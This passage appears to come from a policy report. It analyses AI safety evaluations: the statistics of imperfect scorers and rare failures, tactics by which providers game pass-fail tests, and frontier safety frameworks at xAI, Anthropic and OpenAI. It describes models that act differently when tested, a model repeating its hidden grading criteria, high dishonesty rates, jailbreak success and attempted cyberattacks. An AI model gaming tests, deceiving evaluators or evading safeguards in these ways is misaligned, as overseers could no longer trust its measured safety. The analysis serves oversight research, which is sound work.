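All these calculations assume that the scorer catches every bad answer. Suppose 15 percent of a model's outputs are bad, and the scorer misses 40 percent of them but never flags a clean one. The observed share of bad outputs is then 0.15 × 0.60, or 9 percent. The model appears to have a qualified rate of 91 percent and passes about 88 percent of the time, although its true qualified rate is 85 percent.

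In general, let b be the true share of bad outputs, s the share of bad outputs that the scorer catches (its sensitivity) and c the share of clean outputs that it accepts (its specificity). Then

observed share = b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c)

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the scorer in the example also flagged 2 percent of clean outputs, the observed share would rise from 9 to 10.7 percent and the model would probably fail. Providers therefore benefit from a lenient scorer and have a reason to remove false alarms before looking for missed cases.

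If s and c are known, an assessor can solve for the true share:

b = (observed share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that judge other models' answers. It estimates the two error rates from answers that people have also labelled, and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the labels. In one example, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited test questions, and that interval is still too wide to tell 88 percent from 92.

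*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction works poorly for weak scorers because the denominator becomes small. If a scorer catches 20 percent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, the denominator is 0.1, so a 1-point error in the observed share becomes a 10-point error in the corrected share.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge, used in a commercial system that handles transactions, that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem present. If a scorer caught a fifth of bad outputs and raised no false alarms, a model could produce bad outputs half the time and still score 90 percent. Even if such a scorer flagged nothing, we could infer almost nothing about the true rate of bad outputs.

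For this reason, China's requirement for both a human test and an automated one is valuable. If people find 91 percent of answers clean and software finds 97 percent, the gap is more than five times what chance would typically produce, so the software is probably missing many answers that people would flag. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a more direct check, in which people review a representative sample of the answers that the software scored. The Chinese test method does not require this check.

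Lee and colleagues treat the human label as correct, which is reasonable for arithmetic questions. It is less reasonable for the risks that the Chinese standard leaves undefined, because no calculation can show which of two disagreeing reviewers is right.

### The claim that a pass supports

If the scoring is accurate, a model that scores just over 90 percent probably gives clean answers to at least 88 percent of questions like those in the provider's own bank. An assessor who reports this should also state the size of the bank, the number of questions on each risk, the number of attempts and the scorers' error rates. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the provider padded the bank or kept testing until it got a lucky score.

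A pass doesn't show that 90 percent of answers to real users are clean. The share is probably much higher for ordinary users, most of whom never ask about anything on the list, and may be much lower for people trying to get round the model's training. A pass also doesn't show which of two companies has the safer model, because 93 percent on one company's questions may represent worse behaviour than 91 percent on another's.

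These gaps also exist outside China. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### Rare failures

Suppose a model gives 1,000 clean answers out of 1,000. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails once in 10,000 answers would usually get a perfect score too. To find the highest failure rate f that is reasonably consistent with the result, set the chance of 1,000 clean answers at 5 percent:

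(1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The test therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, failure rates above about 0.3 percent, but not lower ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a stricter two-sided version of this method, which gives 0.37 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate.

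At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would give 3,000 bad answers daily. An attacker who could repeat a request with that failure rate would have an even chance of success after about 230 tries. A tester would need about 3 million clean answers to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even at that rate, a service handling a million requests a day produces about one harmful answer daily.

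Angell and colleagues also measured how much a test can miss by asking only once. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in how many failures to expect in use, since that number is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests.

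Researchers have developed ways to estimate rare failures without millions of trials. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then use the known difference between the two versions to calculate the original rate. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. An outside assessor would need deep access to the model to use this method, and an innocent rewording of the request can change the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

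*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of an extreme behaviour with only ordinary access to the model. The method approaches the behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of each stage, so three stages of one in ten give one in a thousand. The researchers have so far applied it to excessively long and repetitive answers, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

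*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), many of them at Anthropic, extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test. When it used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a factor of ten is a large error for a legal limit. The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test.

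Nazeri and colleagues can prove that the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt is at least a certain amount, even when that chance is tiny. A regulator could use such a proof to show that a model is too dangerous. Certifying that a model is safe requires a proof that the chance is no higher than some amount, and their new method does not improve proofs of that kind.

Ruling out catastrophic answers by direct sampling would take an impossible number of tests. Suppose a model will receive a billion relevant requests and society wants at most a 1 percent chance of one or more catastrophic answers. The failure rate would have to be below one in 100 billion, and demonstrating that by direct sampling would take about 300 billion answers without a failure. The test requests would also have to resemble those of determined attackers, who don't choose their questions at random.

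A 90 percent mark also counts every bad answer equally. If one of the 1,000 answers contained working instructions for a nerve agent and the other 999 were clean, the model would score 99.9 percent and pass, even though the dangerous answer turned up in the test. A drafter could make certain answers an automatic failure, but that wouldn't help in the far more likely case where the model could give such an answer and the sample doesn't contain one.

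Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability would be more useful here than a low failure rate. If a model cannot design a nerve agent even under strong elicitation, the number of requests matters much less. The capability evaluations in the EU Code are meant to provide such evidence.

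## How pass-fail tests are gamed

A provider that wants to pass a test without making its model safer has five main options. It can submit a different version from the one it sells, repeat the test until it passes, choose easy questions, train the model on the test questions, or make the model avoid whole topics. The evidence for these tactics in AI comes mostly from public rankings and benchmarks, not from legal tests. The clearest case of cheating on a legal test comes from the car industry.

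### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US law limits the nitrogen oxides in a diesel car's exhaust. To check a new model, testers run it on rollers in a laboratory at a set sequence of speeds. This makes results comparable, but it also lets a car's computer detect the test.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving, presumably to avoid drawbacks such as higher fuel use. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

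More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars would have kept passing. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* relays a New York Times report that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, first noticed that the cars' emissions on the road did not match their laboratory results. Researchers measured the road emissions with portable instruments carried in the cars. On 18 September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the law, and a week later the agency announced that its checks would include screening for software that circumvents the tests. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

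An AI regulator can learn from this to measure products in ordinary use as well. But a similar discrepancy in a chatbot would be much weaker evidence of cheating. The road tests measured the same pollutant that the limit covered, and ordinary differences in driving could hardly explain a factor of 40. China's 90 percent pass mark applies to questions from the provider's own bank, so a chatbot's score of 70 percent on an outsider's questions would not show that the provider cheated.

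The Clean Air Act also prohibits devices that defeat emissions controls, so Volkswagen's software was illegal in itself. GB/T 45654-2025 has no rule against making a model behave differently in a test. Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software, but AI models may behave differently when they detect a test even if nobody intended it.

### Submitting a different version

A very cautious model passes a safety test easily but may annoy users, so a provider has a reason to test one version and sell another.

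Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers use in their marketing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no guarantee that the ranked version of a model was the one available to the public. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

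An assessor can check for gaming by putting the provider's test questions to the public service. In China, the 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's raw output, while the public service also has filters, which should only raise the pass rate. If the public service scores clearly below the reported rate on the same questions, the provider may have tested a different model or scored its answers too generously. A higher score doesn't show that the original test was sound, because the filters could account for it.

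A more reliable check is to record a digital fingerprint of the model file when the model is tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the provider's servers. Any update changes the fingerprint, so the rule also has to specify which updates require a new test. The Chinese standard requires a mechanism for reassessment after "important" updates but doesn't define the word.

Two versions of a model can also differ for innocent reasons. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that an open DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that developers derived from it said the evidence showed that the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A test result for a DeepSeek model therefore may not apply to products that other companies build from it.

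### Repeating the test until it passes

As calculated earlier, a provider whose model falls just short of the pass mark has a good chance of passing if it keeps trying.

Singh and colleagues analyzed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from Chatbot Arena. They found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first quarter of 2025.

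To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95 percent margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value, so even if Meta's 27 versions had been identical, the best would have scored roughly 20 points too high. The experiment with identical copies is convincing even though many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies.

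A passing score looks the same whether it came from the first attempt or the fifth, so an assessor needs the provider's records. Developers publish few of these. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers filled in none of the basic fields needed to reproduce the results, and the outsiders filled in 16.6 percent.

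Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a provider can test privately, for example to three at a time. A legal test has to allow repeats, because a provider that fails should improve its model and try again. A drafter could require providers to register each attempt before it starts, report all the scores and record what they changed between attempts.

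### Choosing easy questions

Chinese providers write their own question banks, and a provider that adds easy questions can lower the effective pass mark on the required questions to 82 percent or less. The banks are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how common this is, though developers' choice of benchmarks gives some indirect evidence.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), compared DeepSeek's published results for its V4 Pro model with the model's results on CAISI's own tests, some of them unpublished. The model was about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but closer to a model released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests. It scored 90 percent on a public set of difficult science questions, 1 point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and 44 percent on an unpublished programming test, 16 points below Opus 4.6.

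CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so the gap does not seem to come from false figures. DeepSeek may have selected favourable benchmarks or trained its model with them in mind, or the model may be weaker at the skills CAISI added. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have chosen them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

There is also evidence against widespread selective reporting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported with their ability on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of gaming. But the method pools the choices of all eight developers, so it could easily miss a company that reports only the benchmarks where its own models do well.

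The best countermeasure is to have someone other than the provider write at least some of the questions and fix the selection before the test. A lower score on those questions would not prove that the provider had chosen easy questions, but the regulator would not need that proof because it could apply the pass mark to the new score.

### Training on the test questions

The Chinese standard comes close to encouraging providers to train on the test. The State Administration for Market Regulation suggests improving safety by building a bank of risky test questions, using it to optimise the model and then testing again. The standard does not require the provider to keep those questions out of the final test. It is sensible to correct failures that a test reveals, but a good score on practised questions is weak evidence of how the model will answer new ones. If a model has learned clean answers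 to half the bank and gives clean answers to 80 percent of the rest, it scores 90 percent overall.

A model taking a test of ability can depend on having already seen the questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave questions from 20 benchmarks to four base models (models not yet trained to be chatbots) and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test and their correct answers. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

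When Qin and colleagues gave no credit for reproduced questions, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. The correction may exaggerate the effect, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those problems anyway. The result also doesn't prove intent, because copies of a benchmark can enter training data by accident. But the DeepSeek and Tencent models each lost less than 2 points, so developers can apparently avoid most of the problem.

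Models can also learn how a test will score them. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the instructions did not specify how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden scoring program checked.

In a separate experiment, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to test information raises a score. It used 2,048 new four-choice programming tasks whose answers could not be worked out without a private piece of information. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the information for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain, which was 3.2 to 10.3 points.

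A Chinese rule requires providers to update their question banks at least monthly but doesn't specify how many questions must change. A provider that only rewords old questions may keep much of the benefit of training on them. Questions can also repeat without anyone planning it. On Chatbot Arena, where users write the questions, 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

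Training a model on Arena data can raise its later Arena scores. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. With none, the model beat a rival on 23.5 percent of a set of Arena questions. Raising the share to 70 percent increased its win rate to 49.9 percent, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent.

The usual sign of such training is a lower score on altered questions. When Qin and colleagues used slightly modified versions of 89 programming tasks, the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the drop could be because the modified tasks were harder, so an assessor should also test models that cannot have been trained on the originals.

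Secret questions are a stronger protection, but a tester who sends them through the provider's interface reveals them to the provider. To avoid this problem, testers have to run the model on their own computers or replace the questions after each use.

### Blocking topics

A refusal contains no defamation or subversion, so it will normally count as clean in the main Chinese test. A provider can therefore raise its score by training the model to refuse, or to give a harmless stock answer, whenever a question contains certain words. Providers should already have suitable word lists, because the keyword library they use to check training data must have at least 200 entries for each violation of socialist core values and 100 for each form of discrimination.

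Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the other five at most 2.8 percent. The gap persisted in English, so Chinese-language training data cannot explain all of it. It was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023, before the standard existed. The fourth, a DeepSeek model from 2025, refused about 36 percent of the questions.

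High refusal rates on such questions are not necessarily evidence of gaming, because the standard requires models to refuse some questions, and one about an imprisoned dissident might well be among them. Refusals of harmless questions that merely mention a sensitive subject would be better evidence of crude blocking.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak research institute on Asia, comes closer to this. Its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, on topics from cuisine to human rights. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On sensitive topics, Kimi gave official Chinese positions instead of describing the country's politics in about a third of its answers,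 and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. The topic triggered the switch, regardless of the country's relations with China.

CEIAS argues that a model could behave like this and still meet the 5 percent limit on wrongful refusals, because companies probably write the questions themselves. A simpler reason is that an answer that changes the subject is not obviously a refusal, so it might not count towards the limit. It could still fail the main test as unhelpful content, but only if the person judging it applies that category to a general chatbot.

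The researchers asked each question once and used another AI model, Claude, to score the answers. They also accessed the models through an intermediary whose hosts may use different versions or instructions. The results are good evidence of what some users see but weaker evidence of how the developers trained the models.

An assessor can check for blocking by asking pairs of questions that differ in one sensitive word or name, and should count a change of subject as a refusal. The assessor also has to test each language separately. On the ten most sensitive topics, CEIAS marked 24 percent of answers in English as substantially diverted, compared with 59 percent in Mandarin.

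### Results outside the Chinese pass marks

US and British government testers have examined Chinese models for other problems. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) covers jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how often the model agreed with the Communist Party's talking points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

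| Test | Result | Would it count against the model under the Chinese standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of political questions in Chinese | Only for questions the model should answer |
| CEIAS | Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of answers on sensitive topics | Perhaps, as unhelpful content |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English | Probably not |
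| NIST | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for US models | Only if the provider's questions include jailbreaks |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks, and it completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts | Probably not; autonomous cyberattack is not on the list of 31 risks |

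A bad result is evidence of gaming only if the provider did something to raise the official score above the model's performance on similar questions. None of these testers had a provider's question bank, so they couldn't show this. The last three rows mainly show that the Chinese test measures something different from what these testers measured. A provider could take the test honestly, score 95 percent and still release a model that can be broken with a common jailbreak, because the standard doesn't require jailbreaks in the question bank.

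CAISI also has a political task. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the US commerce secretary said when announcing the 2025 results that they showed "American AI dominates". This political role is a reason to be careful with CAISI's comparisons between countries. In the Kimi K3 test, for instance, the testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full ability, so the result does not show whose safeguards were better. CAISI's political role is less of a reason to doubt that Kimi K3 attempted the attacks.

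### The companies that helped to write the standard

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and other developers helped draft the Chinese standard that they have to meet. The State Administration for Market Regulation lists 41 drafting organisations, more than half of them companies.

One reading is that providers made the test easy for themselves to pass. They write their own questions, may use a question bank for training, and face a pass mark that has not risen since 2023.

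The other reading is that nobody could have written a workable test without the companies that run large models. They know what a test costs and which measurements are possible, and industry experts help write technical standards in most fields. The drafters also included universities, the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which had little reason to make political content rules lenient. Some requirements, such as testing the model without its output filter, are inconvenient for providers.

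The list of drafters doesn't show who argued for what, and both readings may be partly right. The need for expertise explains why companies took part, but it is a weak reason for them to also write the questions for their own tests.

### The case for pass marks

The Chinese test stops the crudest forms of cheating. A model that refused everything would fail on the bank of questions it should answer. If that bank has the minimum number of questions on each of its 13 topics, a model could usually refuse every question on one topic and still pass, but almost never on two.

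Monthly updates also make memorisation less useful, provided the new questions are really new. A provider whose model had memorised the old questions would have to start again after each update, and at some point making the model safer may be cheaper.

The strongest argument for a pass mark is that failure is easy to recognise. An official who sees a score of 86 percent does not have to debate whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". To hide the score, a provider has to do something specific, such as omit a failed attempt from a report that its legal representative signs. Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory tests for years, but once the road measurements were known, the company could not argue that emissions of 40 times the limit were a matter of judgement.

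## What a process mandate guarantees and how it is gamed

A process mandate leaves a developer more room for argument than a pass mark does. A reviewer may check whether the developer carried out the required steps, whether it followed its own framework, or whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A developer can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

A complete file, with the framework, the test results and the signed release decision, is good evidence that the developer carried out the steps, although someone could have written up a meeting that never took place. The file also shows whether the developer kept the framework's promises, but only where those promises are precise.

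The file cannot prove that the framework is good enough. A reviewer cannot tell from the file alone whether a tier limit of 60 percent, for example, is sensible or reckless. That judgment requires outside evidence about how test scores relate to harm, and there is very little for catastrophic risks.

A process mandate could still make people safer if planning leads companies to do things they otherwise would not. Researchers have tested this in other industries.

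### Planning laws in other industries

In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to plan how to reduce toxic pollution and to file public progress reports. The laws didn't specify how much a plant had to cut or what methods it had to use. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare plants under these laws with those elsewhere. Plants under the laws had larger falls in toxic releases and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

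Stavins and Miller estimate the difference at 30 percent in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant that funded this research. The research team controlled for other regulation, residents' environmental preferences and differences between plants, but states chose whether to pass the laws, so some other difference between them may explain part of the gap. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that a broader group of state programmes had a smaller effect, reducing average releases by 11 to 15 percent across nearly 6,500 facilities.

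The data have a serious weakness. Plants had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount of it, so a plant could cut its use to just under that amount and keep releasing the chemical without reporting it. In an example from Stavins and Miller, a plant reports 500 pounds each of two chemicals in one year and 495 pounds of only one of them in the next. Its official total falls from 1,000 to 495 pounds, but if it still releases 500 pounds of the other chemical, the real total is 995.

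Massachusetts asked plants why they had stopped reporting a chemical, and about a third answered. The researchers used these answers to estimate why the rest had stopped, and concluded that up to 40 percent of the state's reported decline could come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold. This could affect Bennear's result too, if the planning laws gave plants an extra reason to stay under the threshold. AI developers face a similar temptation, since a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the US state laws and may be nearly as capable as one they cover.

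The evidence on food-safety plans is more limited. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the government required such plans. But the 1996 rules for meat and poultry also set limits on salmonella, so the plans may not account for the whole decline.

### When planning changes what companies do

In the model Stavins and Miller describe, a plant that can cut pollution cheaply will often do so once it has worked out how through planning, while a plant facing expensive cuts will write its plan and change little. Planning duties therefore work best where planning itself tends to uncover ways to reduce the risk. The annual progress reports may also have helped by letting people compare plants within an industry.

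Requiring companies to publish figures but not to plan had less effect in the one industry the team examined closely. Chlorine plants that had to report their releases were no more likely to adopt a cleaner technology than plants that did not have to report.

If AI developers behave like these plants, a process mandate will probably get them to adopt cheap safeguards, such as better logs or a filter on questions about pathogens. It is much less likely to get them to delay releasing a profitable model, which is the safeguard that matters most when a test goes badly.

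Nobody can yet check this with a study like Bennear's. Researchers were able to compare pounds of pollution across thousands of plants, but AI catastrophes are too rare for a similar comparison, and the same few developers operate in all the states with frontier AI laws.

### How reviewers have graded AI frameworks

Researchers can at least examine what developers have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Each framework gets a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and a firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an option ("we may consider").

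Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and the Emirati company G42 with 24. Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21 percent | 54 percent |
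| Finding and describing risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Overall | 18 percent | 54 percent |

The governance gap is the easiest to close, because companies can copy risk committees and internal auditors from banks. For setting limits, even the best practices combined score only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. Most of the companies described dangerous abilities with terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful.

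The study also found that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. That finding seems slightly too strong, because xAI had a numerical limit on how often its models could answer restricted questions.

The researchers graded only published frameworks, using criteria they call aspirational, so a company with careful staff and a short document would do poorly. A score of 18 percent therefore doesn't measure how safe a company is or show that it manages risk badly. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, a separate project that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5.

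For a reviewer, the study's most important limitation is that it checked whether a company had made a promise but did not assess the promise's quality. A company could score well for defining thresholds that were far too high, so even a score of 100 percent would not show that its framework was good enough.

### Limits that never bind

A developer can write a limit that its models are unlikely to reach. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this means a model that could help plan a cyberattack would stay under the threshold if a competitor's model could give the same help.

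Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also had provisions for comparing the risks of their own models with those of other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends this by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company lowering its standards can lead the rest to lower theirs.

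A reviewer in California has reason to question such comparisons because *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), like the New York and Illinois laws, does not count a competitor's chatbot as an alternative source of dangerous information.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's frameworks show how numbers can enter a published document and leave it again. The draft that xAI (2025) published in February applied only to "future models not currently in development". It included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, according to Stelling and colleagues. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for hacking, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. Grok 4 may have been in development in February, in which case the draft did not cover it.

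In the August version, xAI (2025) set two new limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

A limit that permits lying in 49 percent of cases is lenient, and the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". But a week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded it with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues.

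xAI replied that it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit had no exception for coding models. The August text confirms this. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding agents, which act on computers as well as answering questions. California could not have penalised the release under SB 53, which took effect four months later.

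The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the limit, so it is presumably the dishonesty rate. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance could move such a score by about 3 points in either direction, and xAI's limit had no margin for that.

In December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework to comply with the law and kept both limits. The new version dated 30 June (xAI, 2026) contains neither limit and doesn't mention MASK. It refers instead to "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't define the tiers or give the size of the margins.

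xAI's June framework improves on the December version by adding harmful manipulation to the list of risks, promising a full assessment at least once a year and committing the company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Someone checking it against a list of required topics might well prefer it. But a reader can no longer tell from a test score whether xAI kept its promise.

xAI states that it may change its approach as it gains experience, and dropping a poor test such as MASK is defensible. The company may also have given the EU AI Office a fuller version with measurable tiers, as the Code requires. The June document does not explain why the limits disappeared, however, so a reviewer should ask xAI for the justification that SB 53 requires.

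Google DeepMind also made its framework less precise in 2025. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI dangerously speeding up AI research, while the newer one refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The newer version also replaces the names of three safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found no clear justification for the changes, but they caution that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practice.

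### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to apply certain safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain ability. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. That commitment had never been absolute, because Anthropic had written in the earlier version that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

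Anthropic explained the change openly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Stelling and colleagues cite the revision as an example of a company explaining a weaker promise instead of quietly rewording it.

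Karnofsky's account is probably the best available evidence on how a strict framework can distort testing. If a high score would force a company to stop, everyone involved has a reason to hope for a low one and may quit looking for dangerous abilities too soon. A looser framework reduces that pressure, but it also requires less of the company when the score is high.

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The more detailed promises are therefore in the voluntary scaling policy, and an auditor could report full compliance with the legal framework without reading that policy.

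The separation is defensible because companies would probably publish fewer plans if every published plan became legally binding. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers what Anthropic says about its voluntary policy. Anthropic could change the policy freely, but it would risk breaking the law if it falsely claimed to have followed it.

### OpenAI and the first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated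 California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said proxy tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group showed that the model lacked this autonomy, though it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

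Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

The dispute is about whether OpenAI followed its framework. Nobody seems to deny that it ran tests, held an internal review and published a report, so a reviewer who checked only whether it had taken those steps could have found nothing missing.

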